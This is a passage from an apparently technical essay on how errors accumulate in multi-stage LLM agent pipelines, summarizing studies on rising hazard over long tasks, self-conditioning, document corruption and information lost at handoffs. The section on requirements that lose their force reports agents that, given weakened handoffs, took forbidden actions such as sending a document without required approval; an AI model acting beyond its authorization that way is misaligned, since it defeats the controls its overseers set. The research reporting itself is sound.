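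More data of the same kind would rarely expose the mistake. Zhao proves that if success on each task would only fall as the task got longer, a single survival curve can fit the final results, as if every short task were the beginning of a longer one. Testing that assumption requires checking whether runs are still correct at a fixed point partway through, on tasks that do begin the same way.

Zhao built such tasks from simple arithmetic. The model receives a starting number and two lists. At each step it multiplies the current number by the next entry in one list and adds the next entry in the other, and must report every result. Each 24-step problem is the first half of a 48-step problem. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted 100 problems eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when the problem ended there, and in 573 of 800 (72%) when the problem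 went on to 48 steps. It did worse with the longer version on 65 problems and better on 17. Later comparisons on new problems gave differences of 14, 13 and 10 percentage points.

The longer problems did worse mainly in the later steps. With the model's recommended settings, results for the two lengths were almost equal after six steps and only 2 points apart after 18. On steps 19 to 24, 1.8% of the runs that were still correct failed if the problem ended at step 24, compared with 13.4% if it continued for another 24 steps. In another set of the shorter problems, the failure rate on these steps was 5.4%, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

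A longer problem requires the model to produce more results and to find each entry in longer lists. Zhao separated these effects by giving the model the long lists but asking for only the first 24 results. On the first 24 steps, the longer lists accounted for a loss of 11.5 points and the request for more results for 1.3. An extra instruction, needed to tell the model where to stop, offset 3.3 points, leaving a total loss of 9.5. The longer lists added only 144 tokens to the prompt, far fewer than usually cause trouble for language models. But they also led the model to write 42% more, so it may have trouble either finding the right entry or reasoning accurately at greater length.

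The effect was larger in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Zhao compared lengths of 48 and 96 because 48 steps were easy for this model. Accuracy on the first 48 steps was 31.5 points lower in the longer problems. Longer lists accounted for 16.9 points of the drop, and this time the request for more results also had an effect, of 11.4 points. Some of the loss came from 69 of the 800 longer runs, which produced no readable answer. Even if all 69 had been right on the first 48 steps, the gap would be at least 22.8 points.

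Asking for more steps lowered accuracy on the early ones even when the steps didn't build on one another. When Zhao wrote out each calculation separately, with its correct starting number, Qwen3-8B got all of the first 24 right in 99.9% of runs that asked for 24 calculations and in about 96% of runs that asked for 48.

Zhao's data also give direct evidence, within runs of a single length, that the hazard rises. If the second half of a 48-step problem were as risky as the first, a run with an 80% chance of getting the first half right would have a 64% chance of getting both halves right. In the first experiment, the share of runs that got all 48 steps right was 49.5 percentage points below what this rule predicts from the first halves. For gpt-oss-20b at 96 steps, it was 13.2 points below. These predictions use averages over 100 problems, so the hazard may not have risen in every problem.

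In this task, the hazard rises within a run, and the same early steps are also harder in longer problems. Results recorded only at the end combine the two effects. On one set of problems, the same method gave a *k* of 7.5 from final results alone and 4.2 from checkpoints within the 48-step runs. The method tends to overestimate *k*, so the size of this gap means little. But the same pattern of non-overlapping estimates appeared in only one of 240 simulations in which the early steps were equally hard at both lengths.

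It is unclear how much of this applies to METR's tasks, because Zhao tested two open models on arithmetic, without tools or actions. Still, the experiments show that the estimates of *k* for GPT-5 and the others have two possible explanations, which call for different pipeline designs. Shorter stages help on their own if risk builds up as an agent works, but if long tasks are risky because of what they contain, shorter stages help only if they also receive less material.

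In Zhao's second halves, Qwen3-8B received steps 25 to 48 as a new 24-step problem, with both advantages, short lists and the correct starting number. It failed on between 1.4% and 4.6% of each block of six steps, about the same as in the first half of the work. A pipeline stage that still has to search the company's complete accounts for its six figures would gain less. In a real pipeline, someone or something must also verify the starting number first.

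### Step count or context length?

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the amount of text. Mittal tested nine older models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, on tasks such as tracking account balances or applying a series of edits to a short string. Each model performed the same operations in three settings: one instruction per turn with the full history, one instruction per turn with a shortened history, and all instructions in a single prompt.

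Each time the number of operations doubled, the log-odds of success fell by 0.44 with the full history, 0.69 with the shortened history and 0.40 with the single prompt. A 50% chance of success would therefore drop to 39%, 33% and 40% respectively. Success declined faster with the shortened history than with the full one, but it should have declined more slowly if a long context were the problem. Mittal therefore concludes that the decline comes from the number of steps.

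But the shortened history was also missing some of the model's own earlier work, as Mittal acknowledges. The comparison is good evidence that careless trimming does harm, but weaker evidence that extra text is harmless, because the trimming removed both useful and useless parts of the history. Zhao's comparison isolates the effect of extra text better, since the additional list entries were of no use for the first 24 results. The two findings are compatible if models do better with a record of their own work and worse with material they must search but don't need.

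Mittal also describes the decline as a "geometric law", meaning a constant hazard. The geometric curve fitted best of three simple curves in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Mittal argues that the hazard nevertheless rises within a run, because the share of correct steps fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. These figures seem to include steps taken after a run had already gone wrong. If so, the share of correct steps would fall even under a constant hazard. For example, an agent with a 5% chance of error per step and no ability to recover is right 60% of the time at step 10 and 36% of the time at step 20.

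Mittal's one task with tools provides better evidence against a constant hazard. The model follows a chain of links that it can discover only one at a time. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time with two or four links, 87% of the time with eight, and 13% of the time with sixteen. A constant hazard would have given about 75% with sixteen. The published rates are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 attempts at each length, but a drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the result has the same ambiguity as METR's data, because a sixteen-link task may be harder from the first link.

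Some of the paper's numbers are unsafe to use in an error budget. Mittal starts from an average success rate of 61% per step and projects that agents would complete 42% of 8-step tasks and 24% of 100-step tasks. Under the geometric law, that rate would give about 2% for 8 steps and practically zero for 100.

Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Agentic Data Systems*, suggests that, "if this replicates", teams should prioritize checks between steps over managing what the model sees. For Qwen3-8B on Zhao's arithmetic, the priorities would be reversed. Shortening the lists would recover the whole loss on the first 24 steps, but asking for half as many results would recover almost none of it.

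## How do small deviations grow when each step builds on the last?

The product rule counts a run as failed at its first mistake, regardless of what follows. When deviations vary in size, the result depends heavily on later stages, which can shrink a small deviation or enlarge it. An early mistake can also make later ones more likely.

### Gain

Suppose each stage multiplies the deviation it receives by a gain *g* and then adds a deviation *a* of its own. After *n* stages the total is

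*a* × (1 + *g* + *g*² + … + *g*ⁿ⁻¹).

If every stage adds a deviation of 1, small differences in the gain matter a great deal:

| Gain | After 10 stages | After 20 stages | After 40 stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 8.8 | 9.9 |
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| 1.1 | 15.9 | 57.3 | 443 |

With a gain of 0.9, the total never reaches 10, however long the chain. A gain of 1 gives the worst-case rule for the steel plates, because the plates don't shrink or stretch one another. If the added deviations are random, independent and centered on zero, they partly cancel, as the plates' deviations did. With a standard deviation of 1 per stage, the total after 20 stages has a standard deviation of 2.3 for a gain of 0.9, 4.5 for a gain of 1 and 14.5 for a gain of 1.1. Cancellation makes the totals smaller, but it doesn't stop the growth when the gain is above 1.

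The gain also affects which stage needs the tightest tolerance. At a gain of 1.1 per stage, a deviation introduced in the first of 20 stages is six times as large by the end, so precision matters most at the start. At a gain of 0.9, only 14% of that deviation is left.

When the error is in a number, one can often calculate the gain. Suppose a company's revenue rose from $100 million to $104 million, and the extraction agent reports the second figure 1% too high, as $105.04 million. The analysis agent then calculates growth of 5.04% instead of 4%, which is 26% too high. This step multiplies the relative error by 26 because it subtracts two similar numbers.

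Text has no such formula, but the same distinction applies. A stage damps an error if it returns to the source and corrects the claim, or leaves the claim out. It amplifies the error if it draws further conclusions from it, for example by recommending the shares because growth looks strong. *The Delegation Danger Band* (2026) tested whether models damp an outdated conclusion inherited from another agent. Strong models resisted it when they also had a current, well-supported note that contradicted it, because they could compare the two. When given only the outdated conclusion and the underlying evidence, every model tested tended to follow the conclusion, and accuracy fell by 33 to 78 percentage points.

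### Drifting into unfamiliar situations

In imitation learning, a program learns to act by copying an expert's recorded decisions. One trained on a good driver's steering sees almost nothing but the middle of the road. If it drifts toward the edge, it has no examples to follow, so it steers badly and drifts further. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates a result by Ross and Bagnell that a learner that errs with probability ε in the situations an expert encounters can make up to *T*²ε mistakes in *T* steps when it acts by itself.

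*T* is squared because there are *T* opportunities for a first mistake, and each can spoil up to *T* steps. If ε is 0.1% and the learner gets everything wrong after its first mistake, it makes an average of 4.9 mistakes in 100 steps and 18.8 in 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the mistakes. This growth must eventually slow, because a run can't contain more mistakes than steps. Beyond 1/ε steps, here 1,000, the limit of *T*²ε is higher than the number of steps and is no longer informative.

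Quadratic growth makes flawed runs worse, but the share of flawless runs is still the 90.5% that the product rule gives for 100 steps. The growth therefore matters when a pipeline processes a batch of records, because 50 wrong records are worse than one. It matters much less if any error makes the pipeline's result worthless.

Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger, which trains the learner on situations it gets into itself. The learner acts, the expert gives the right action at each step, and these examples join the training data for the next round. The extra cost then grows roughly as *uT*ε, where ε is the error rate in the learner's own situations and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, *u* is a small constant and the extra cost grows linearly with *T*.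 But if one wrong action can ruin the rest of the run, *u* is about *T* and the growth is quadratic again. Similarly, in the gain model, a single deviation of 1 adds up to at most 10 over all later stages at a gain of 0.9, but at a gain of 1 it adds another 1 at every remaining stage.

Later theory makes quadratic growth look less inevitable. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyzes plain copying of an expert with the logarithmic loss, which is also the standard training objective for language models. If the number of demonstrations is fixed and the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the learner's shortfall grows only linearly with the length of the task, even though the learner never practices in the situations its own actions lead to. If the reward for a whole run is capped at a fixed amount, the shortfall needn't grow at all, and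 it did not grow in the paper's experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game.

This doesn't contradict the older result, which takes the error rate per step as given. Longer demonstrations contain more decisions to learn from, so the error rate can fall as the task gets longer. But the argument requires a learner that uses the same parameters at every step and can represent the expert exactly. The quadratic growth returns if each step has a separate policy, and it can also return if the expert acts partly at random. An agent pipeline often has a different prompt or model at each stage, and usually nobody has trained it on complete runs, so I would not count on the better guarantee.

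### Errors that make further errors more likely

What a language model writes becomes part of its own input, so its mistakes can affect what it writes next, even on a familiar task. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, studied this with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives common five-letter words integer values from −99 to 99. At each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running sum. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce that many failures.

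When a model adds to a wrong running sum, the error carries forward at the same size, which is a gain of 1. Sinha and colleagues removed this effect from their accuracy measure by scoring each update separately. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous sum, even if that sum was wrong. Accuracy still fell as the runs went on.

Accuracy could fall during a long conversation because of its length or because of the mistakes in it. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, set the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was still lower than on the first turn, so length did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Their explanation is that models learn to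 continue a text in the most likely way, so a history full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely.

Larger models stayed accurate for much longer. When the history contained no errors, models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100. But they still did worse when the history contained errors, so increasing model size did not eliminate self-conditioning.

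Reasoning removed the effect of earlier errors. In thinking mode, the Qwen3 models, which reinforcement learning has trained to reason before they answer, were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because the training rewards correct results over likely continuations, or because the model no longer sees its reasoning from earlier turns. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Reasoning also allowed much longer calculations within one turn. GPT-5 could add more than 2,100 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, while DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could add no more than six.

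Sinha and colleagues also tried three other remedies:

- **Self-checking.** They told models to verify the previous sum before each update. This helped Gemma3 models at first, but the checks filled up the context window and accuracy then collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors in the check itself.
- **A sliding window.** Gemma3 12B did better when it saw only the most recent turns, and better still as the window shrank.
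- **Majority voting.** Taking the most common of several answers at each turn helped the same model only slightly, and less than spending the same number of tokens on step-by-step reasoning.

The sliding window probably succeeded because the latest sum contains everything the model needs from the past, so the window removes old mistakes without losing anything useful. That would explain the apparent conflict with Mittal's finding that a shortened history did harm. In most pipelines, the latest result doesn't contain all the history that later steps need.

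Self-conditioning can raise a model's error rate to a plateau rather than increasing it indefinitely. Suppose the rate is 2% after a flawless history and rises by half a percentage point for each percentage point of errors in the history. It then climbs toward 4% and levels off. If it rises by 0.9 points instead, it approaches 20%, but slowly, reaching only about 9% after 100 steps. These numbers are invented, but they show that the strength of the feedback can matter more than the initial error rate.

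It is less clear how often self-conditioning causes failures in real agents. Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of them, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. Typically, an agent kept repeating an earlier mistake. But an agent may also repeat a failed search because it has no better idea, and the annotations can't distinguish that from self-conditioning.

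### Which part of the work goes wrong?

Keeping a running sum requires looking up each number, adding it and remembering the total. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) scored such abilities separately in a 400-step ledger task. At each step, Qwen3-8B without reasoning received a record with a short code and two integers. It had to write how many records it had processed, copy the code in capitals and add the integers, or report a duplicate if the code had appeared before.

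In 20 runs, the counter was right in all 8,000 steps. Errors in processing the current record stayed at roughly 0.4% to 0.5% per step, but errors in recognizing duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. Part of this rise comes from the test design, since a repeat 300 steps after the original can only occur late. But the model also mistook new records for duplicates more often, once in 3,860 before step 200 and 39 times in 3,740 after it.

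Serval also put a block of irrelevant text before every record. The counter then went wrong in all 20 runs, while the processing of current records showed no clear change. Adding a list of the codes seen so far, which was meant to help with duplicates, also broke the counter in every run. A team that measured only the processing of individual records would have concluded that the extra text was harmless.

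Serval then changed the counter in one of the model's own answers, making it 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model went on counting from the wrong number. When each later message stated the correct count, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps. The reminder in effect reduced the gain from 1 to 0. With irrelevant text present, the model made counter errors in 15 of 20 runs without the reminder and in none of 20 with it.

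These reminders came from a program that had the right answer. That is realistic for a counter, because ordinary code can count records and there is little reason to use a language model for it. Such reminders are harder to provide for a conclusion in a financial report, because a program would have to redo the analysis to supply the right one.

### Damage to documents

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured accumulated damage in tasks closer to office work. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, contains 310 sets of real documents from 52 fields, including accounting ledgers, recipes and music notation. The model receives a document, some related files it doesn't need, and an editing instruction.

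Checking thousands of edits against correct answers would be expensive, so the test uses only edits that can be reversed. For example, the model might split a ledger into one file per expense type and then, in a new session, merge the files by date. A perfect model would restore the original. After ten round trips, or 20 interactions, a program compares the result with the original. Each field has its own scoring program. For recipes, ingredients and steps each make up 40% of the score, and tips make up 20%. Writing 0.2 kg of butter instead of 200 g doesn't lower the score, but changing 200 g to 800 g lowers it a lot.

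The three best of the 19 models lost about 25% of the content on average, and the average loss across all 19 was about half. The table shows scores out of 100 for five of the models. A critical failure is a round trip that lowers the score by at least 10 points.

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | Score after 20 | Runs with a critical failure | Share of loss from critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
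| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 38% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 | 50% | 86% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55% | 81% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 64.1 | 61% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 48.3 | 72% | 93% |

GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after one round trip but were 16 points apart after ten, so short tests did not reliably predict results over long runs. Results also varied by field. Of the 19 models, 17 preserved Python code almost perfectly, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best overall, reached a score of 98 in only 11 of the 52 fields.

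These scores are from spring 2026 and probably understate what current models can do. OpenAI's models improved from 14.7 (GPT-4o) to 71.5 (GPT-5.4) in 16 months. The test was also harsh because nobody checked the work between edits. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a follow-up from the three researchers' employer, stresses that deployed systems can reduce the damage with verification and specialized tools. Basic tools alone did not help in the benchmark. GPT-5.4 scored 68.3 with tools for reading and writing files and running code, compared with 71.5 without them.

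When Laban and colleagues extended the runs to 100 interactions, scores kept falling, but more slowly than before. Each additional 1,000 tokens of document length lowered GPT-5.4's score by 0.7 points after two interactions and 3.6 after 20. They describe this effect as snowballing, but the loss grew only about fivefold while the number of interactions grew tenfold. The variety of edits mattered more. In a smaller comparison, GPT-5.4 scored 87.1 after repeating one edit and its inverse ten times, and 66.9 after a mixture of edits. A pipeline whose stages all do different jobs is more like the mixture.

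### Why the average misleads

The three best models had an average of 75% of a document left after 20 interactions. Their runs didn't lose content at a steady rate, though a loss of 1.4% per interaction would produce the same average. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost an average of 19.2 points per run to critical failures. Only 38% of its runs had one, so an affected run lost about 50 points this way. Smaller losses totaled about 3 points per run. Most of its documents therefore stayed in fairly good condition, while a minority were badly damaged.

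Gemini's losses were uneven. Within the first four interactions, 13% of its runs had a critical failure, while 62% still hadn't had one after 20. If losses were steady and a document became unusable once it had lost 10% of its content, every document would be usable after nine interactions and none after ten, so it would make sense to stop every run after nine. With uneven losses, that rule would let through many ruined documents and cut short many runs that were going well.

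Rare failures are also easy to miss in testing. Gemini had a critical failure in 6.5% of first round trips, so a developer who tests ten has about an even chance of seeing no critical failures.

For damage of this kind, an error budget is more useful than a tolerance stack. The sum of the average losses at each stage matches almost no actual run. A team can instead count the runs that fail severely and decide how many it will accept. Severe failures should be easier to detect than gradual degradation, though this depends on the type of failure. The weaker models mostly deleted content, which a program can detect by counting the entries in a ledger before and after an edit. The strongest models mostly kept the entries but introduced errors into them, which counting would not detect.

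## What is lost when one stage hands its work to the next?

A pipeline can lose accuracy at a handoff even if every stage does its job. Suppose an extraction agent is asked to list a company's revenue for each year, and it correctly lists $100 million for 2024 and $125 million for 2025. A footnote in the accounts explains that the company moved its year-end, so the 2025 figure covers 15 months. The agent's instructions don't mention footnotes, and it leaves this one out. The analysis agent then reports 25% growth, although monthly revenue hasn't changed.

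The analysis agent had no way to notice, because it worked only from the table. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, express this with a theorem called the data processing inequality. If *Y* is the right answer, *C* the context an agent has and *M* the message it writes from that context, then

I(*Y*; *C*) ≥ I(*Y*; *M*),

where I is the amount of information that one thing carries about another. A message can't contain more about the answer than the context behind it, so an ideal single agent with the whole context does at least as well as a pipeline that passes messages. *PACE* (2026) gives two conditions for applying this to real agents. Both designs must have the same budget of reasoning tokens, and the single agent must reason as well in a long context as in a short one. Zhao's experiments with longer lists showed that the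 second condition can fail.

Ordinary software can lose information too. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) describes programs that cut a tool's output to a fixed length before an agent reads it. If the fields always come in the same order and the program keeps only the beginning, it cuts the fields near the end, however important they are.

### The Decomposition Tax

The inequality gives no figure for the loss. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, measured it by changing only whether later stages could see the original problem. Their main pipeline solves mathematics problems in four stages: listing the quantities and the question, setting up the calculation, carrying it out, and formatting the answer. In the strict version, each later stage sees only the previous stage's output. In the other, each later stage is "re-grounded", meaning that it also sees the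 original problem. The "decomposition tax" is the difference in accuracy between the two versions.

The study covered 21 open-weight models with 1 to 24 billion parameters and two benchmarks, GSM-Hard (word problems with awkward numbers) and MATH-500 (competition problems). Each test ran the same 200 problems through both versions. In the main set of tests, gemma-3-12B had the largest loss, on MATH-500, where it solved 15.0% of the problems in the strict pipeline, 55.5% with re-grounding, and 79.5% in a single call with no pipeline. Of the 20 models that could run the four-stage pipeline with the same output limit, 17 had a statistically clear loss on MATH-500 and 16 on GSM-Hard.

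In comparisons where a single call beat the strict pipeline by more than five points, re-grounding (showing the problem again) recovered a median of 63% of the gap. The rest of the gap came from splitting the work. Even with re-grounding, the four-stage pipeline beat a single call in only 17 of 104 comparisons.

Re-grounded stages read more text, so the extra length rather than the content might have helped them. To test this on GSM-Hard, Bu and colleagues replaced all but at most one word of the problem with blanks, which kept at least 60% of the extra tokens. Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 1 point on the three models they tried. Showing half the words recovered almost none of the loss, and showing three quarters recovered 15% to 40%. A partial reminder is of little use when the missing words may include the one condition that matters. The study didn't test whether the strict pipeline would improve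 if it used the extra tokens for its own reasoning.

### How one instruction changes the loss

Much of the loss depends on what a stage is told to pass on. Bu and colleagues varied the instruction for one stage of a three-stage pipeline. They told the stage to pass on either "the numerical quantities given and exactly what is asked" or the same plus "every relationship stated between them", and to write either prose or a list. The table shows gemma-3-12B's loss on MATH-500 in percentage points.

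| What the stage passes on | Prose | List |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities, question and relationships | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| Quantities and question only | 11.5 | 36.5 |

Suppose a problem states that a shirt costs $20 less than a coat and that two shirts cost as much as one coat. A list of the quantities, such as "$20, two shirts, one coat", contains every number in the problem but omits how the prices are related, so nobody can work out the price of the coat from it. Prose is safer, perhaps because it is hard to write a full sentence without saying how its parts are related.

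Gemma-3-12B is an extreme case. Averaged over nine models, dropping the relationships added 6.3 points to the loss and writing a list added 5.2. But when the output had to be a list, asking for the relationships reduced the loss for all nine models on MATH-500 and for three of four on GSM-Hard. The phrase "numerical quantities" also seems to have caused some of the loss. Rewording the three-stage pipeline without mathematical vocabulary reduced the loss caused by the short list by 11.5 to 35 points for each of seven models, though similar rewording of a four-stage pipeline didn't reduce Gemma-3-12B's loss.

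### Which stage should see the problem again?

Letting a stage see the original problem again, or re-grounding it, can help more late in a pipeline than early, even though later stages depend on earlier ones. Bu and colleagues tested this with a pipeline in which the first stage restated the whole problem, the second reduced it to a list of quantities, and the third had to solve it from the list. Re-grounding the third stage worked better than re-grounding the second for all seven models on both benchmarks. For gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, re-grounding the third stage recovered 23.5 of the 25 points of accuracy that re-grounding every stage recovered. Re-grounding the second stage lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. That stage already had a full restatement of the problem, but its instructions still made it discard most of the information.

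When a pipeline has several lossy handoffs, it is harder to predict which stage needs to see the problem again. The team's rule was that a stage would need it if it received a condensed message and could only write down expressions to compute. A stage that could reason step by step would not, since it might reconstruct what was missing. Before running two new pipelines, they made seven predictions, four of which would decide between this rule and a simpler one. The rule failed on three of the four, and the last could not be scored. In one of the new pipelines, two stages received the same kind of condensed list. Gemma-3-12B gained 9 points when the restricted stage saw the problem again and 46 points when the stage that could reason freely saw it, the opposite of what the rule predicted.

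The stage that does most of the reasoning may be the one that most needs to see the original problem. But in that pipeline, the same stage also had the freedom to reason, so the test can't separate the two explanations. A team therefore has to give the original problem to one stage at a time and measure the gain. With 200 problems, a gain of less than about 5.5 points could easily be chance.

### When an earlier stage passes on a false result

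So far, no stage has passed on anything false. *Re-Derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a companion study by the same team, inserted a false intermediate step and a wrong answer into the first stage's output, then re-grounded none, one, two or all three of the later stages. It used 120 GSM-Hard problems, a similar four-stage pipeline and four open models with their reasoning mode off.

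The main measure, matched retention, is a pipeline's accuracy with the fault divided by its accuracy without it, with the same stages re-grounded in both runs. Qwen3-14B's strict pipeline solved 56.7% of the problems without the fault and 20.8% with it, so it retained 37% of its accuracy. With all three later stages re-grounded, it solved 86.7% and 60.0%, so it retained 69%. The runs are matched because re-grounding also improves accuracy when there is no fault. Dividing the re-grounded pipeline's 60.0% by the strict pipeline's 56.7% would give 106%, which would wrongly suggest that the fault had improved accuracy.

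| Model | Strict, no fault | Re-grounded, no fault | Single call | Retention, strict | Retention, re-grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 56.7% | 86.7% | 83.3% | 37% | 69% |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.2% | 80.8% | 81.7% | 29% | 71% |
| Phi-4 | 83.3% | 82.5% | 77.5% | 23% | 71% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.0% | 38.3% | 51.7% | 67% | 96% |

Llama-3.1-8B's high retention is not a sign of robustness. Its strict pipeline solved so few problems that the fault had no detectable effect.

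The other three recovered because they could work out the right result from the problem itself. When Bu and colleagues blanked out every word of the problem, Qwen3-14B solved 19.2%, about the same as when it saw no problem. Revealing more words raised accuracy in all four models, although prompt length hardly changed. Seeing every earlier message did not make up for not seeing the problem, since those messages contained the false result. Adding these messages to the re-grounded stages made no clear difference for three models and lowered Llama's accuracy by 7.5 points.

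A team that wants the most correct answers should re-ground two stages, although the study concludes that one is enough. On Qwen3-14B, re-grounding only the stage that received the false result raised retention, the ratio of accuracy with the fault to accuracy without it, to 76%. This took about 60 extra tokens per problem in a pipeline that used 918. Re-grounding a second stage raised accuracy from 53.3% to 60.0% with the fault and from 70.0% to 86.7% without it. Retention fell to 69% only because accuracy rose proportionally more without the fault.

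### The inspector and the single call

The team also added an inspector, an extra agent that reviews and corrects the work. Faulty pipelines were 36 to 61 points more accurate with an inspector that could see the original problem than with one that could not. The blind inspector changed no results for the two Qwen models. In pipelines without a fault, it lowered accuracy by 19 points for Phi-4 and 13 points for Llama. A checker therefore needs something besides the work it is checking, wherever it is placed in the pipeline.

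The inspector that was given the problem brought Qwen3-14B to 81.7%, close to the 83.3% that the model reached in a single call. This inspector may have solved each problem again. Solving a word problem again takes little work, but for a financial report the inspector would have to recheck the accounts and repeat much of the earlier stages' work.

Even without a fault, the strict pipeline scored 12.5 to 31.7 points lower than a single call for three of the four models. For Phi-4 it scored 5.8 points higher, which could be chance. A simpler three-stage pipeline scored about the same as a single call for all four models. There is little reason to build a pipeline for problems this small. Teams build pipelines for work that needs separate tools or permissions, or that involves more material than one call can handle, and neither study tested such work.

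### How far do these results reach?

Both studies used small open models, problems with a single numerical answer, and an unusually strict pipeline. Common agent frameworks pass on more than the last message, so real losses may be smaller. In the one task outside mathematics that *The Decomposition Tax* could measure cleanly, all four comparisons showed a smaller loss than in mathematics, including one of 7.5 points instead of 27. Newer models also lose accuracy. Gemma-4-12B solves 86.5% of MATH-500 in a single call but lost 37 points in the strict pipeline.

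*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) provides better evidence on frontier models. Liu tested GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and four weaker models in 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one game, lamps show how to set two dials, and pressing a button starts a countdown that the player doesn't know about. Liu compared a single agent that played eight rounds and kept its whole history with a chain of eight agents that each played one round and left the next a note of at most 300 characters. Over the last four rounds, the single GPT-6 Astra agent reached the goal 82% of the time and the chain 65%. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the figures were 74% and 57%.

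Most of the loss arose because each agent wrote its note from the previous note and one round of play. If a rule only becomes clear after several rounds, no agent sees enough to work it out, and none writes down the observations that would have revealed it. Changing agents did no harm, since new agents with the complete record did as well as the single agent. The length limit was not the main problem, because each game's designer had stated all its rules in 300 characters.

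Liu then let each writer read the record of all earlier rounds, while the next player still received only 300 characters. On the ten games with the largest losses, this recovered 82% of the loss for GPT-6 Astra and 70% for GPT-6.1 Sol. These figures probably overstate the benefit, because some of those games will have had bad luck in the original chain. Over all 56 games, GPT-6.1 Sol recovered about 61%. For a pipeline that keeps a running summary, the remedy is to store the full record and write each new summary from it.

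Better instructions to the writer hardly helped. Liu asked for evidence, for revisions of the old note, and for a list of confirmed and open points, but none of these came close to the benefit of reading the record. Asking for relationships had a large effect in the mathematics pipeline because the writer there already had the relationships and only needed to be told to keep them, whereas Liu's writer had not yet identified the rule.

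The loss still occurred with stronger models, but in harder games. GPT-6.1 Sol lost almost nothing in games it could solve within two rounds.

### Requirements that lose their force

A handoff can mention a requirement without making clear that it is binding. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) built office tasks in which an action, such as sending a document to a supplier, needed an approval that was missing. A reviewer correctly identified the missing approval, another model call wrote the handoff, and a third agent chose an action without seeing the original policy. One handoff described the approval as a formality, and the last agent tried to send the document.

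After several rounds of compression, 97% of handoffs had weakened or dropped the requirement, and 32% of runs ended in a forbidden action. The exact rate of forbidden actions means little outside the experiment, because the last agent was told to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to let mere caveats stop it. The effects of repairing the handoff are still informative. In one comparison, adding a clear label that the action must stop reduced the rate of forbidden actions from 81% to zero, while stating which approval was missing reduced it only to 73%.

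In another test, telling the last agent to check its authorization also reduced forbidden actions, from 85% to 2%. The handoffs stayed as damaged as before, so testing only the final action would have missed the problem. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) reports a similar loss with private information, where summaries kept the facts but dropped the rules about who may see them.

### Agents that each hold part of the information

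In a fixed pipeline, a later stage usually can't ask an earlier one a question. *The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that could ask each other questions. It gave each of two agents half of the information needed for a task and let them exchange messages. In a maze, for example, each agent could see only some of the squares. The study covered 32 tasks and 11 models, with 50 runs of each combination, and scored answers from 0 to 1.

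The comparison included a useful control, in which one agent received both halves separately and had to combine them.

| Type of task | One agent, complete problem | One agent, two halves | Two agents, one half each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes and other spatial tasks | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Networks and family trees | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Schedules and logic puzzles | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.74 |

One agent could easily combine the halves, so 80% to 86% of the loss came from having to combine them through conversation. Stronger models lost less, with GPT-5 averaging 0.99 alone and 0.93 with a copy of itself.

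Sun and colleagues used a language model to check the failed conversations for four faults: stating things that neither agent had been given, not asking each other for missing facts, not combining their information before answering, and accepting an answer without working it out again. At least two of these faults occurred in 67% of failed runs, all four in 22%, and exactly one in 20%. Failure to combine information never occurred alone. An error budget with a separate allowance for each fault would therefore count many failures more than once, and removing one fault would leave many of those runs with another.

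Adding four instructions, one to address each fault, recovered 38% of the loss (95% interval: 24% to 52%). The instructions required the agents to name the source of each claim, ask a specific question, write out the combined information, and recompute the answer before finishing.

### When a handoff is worth its cost

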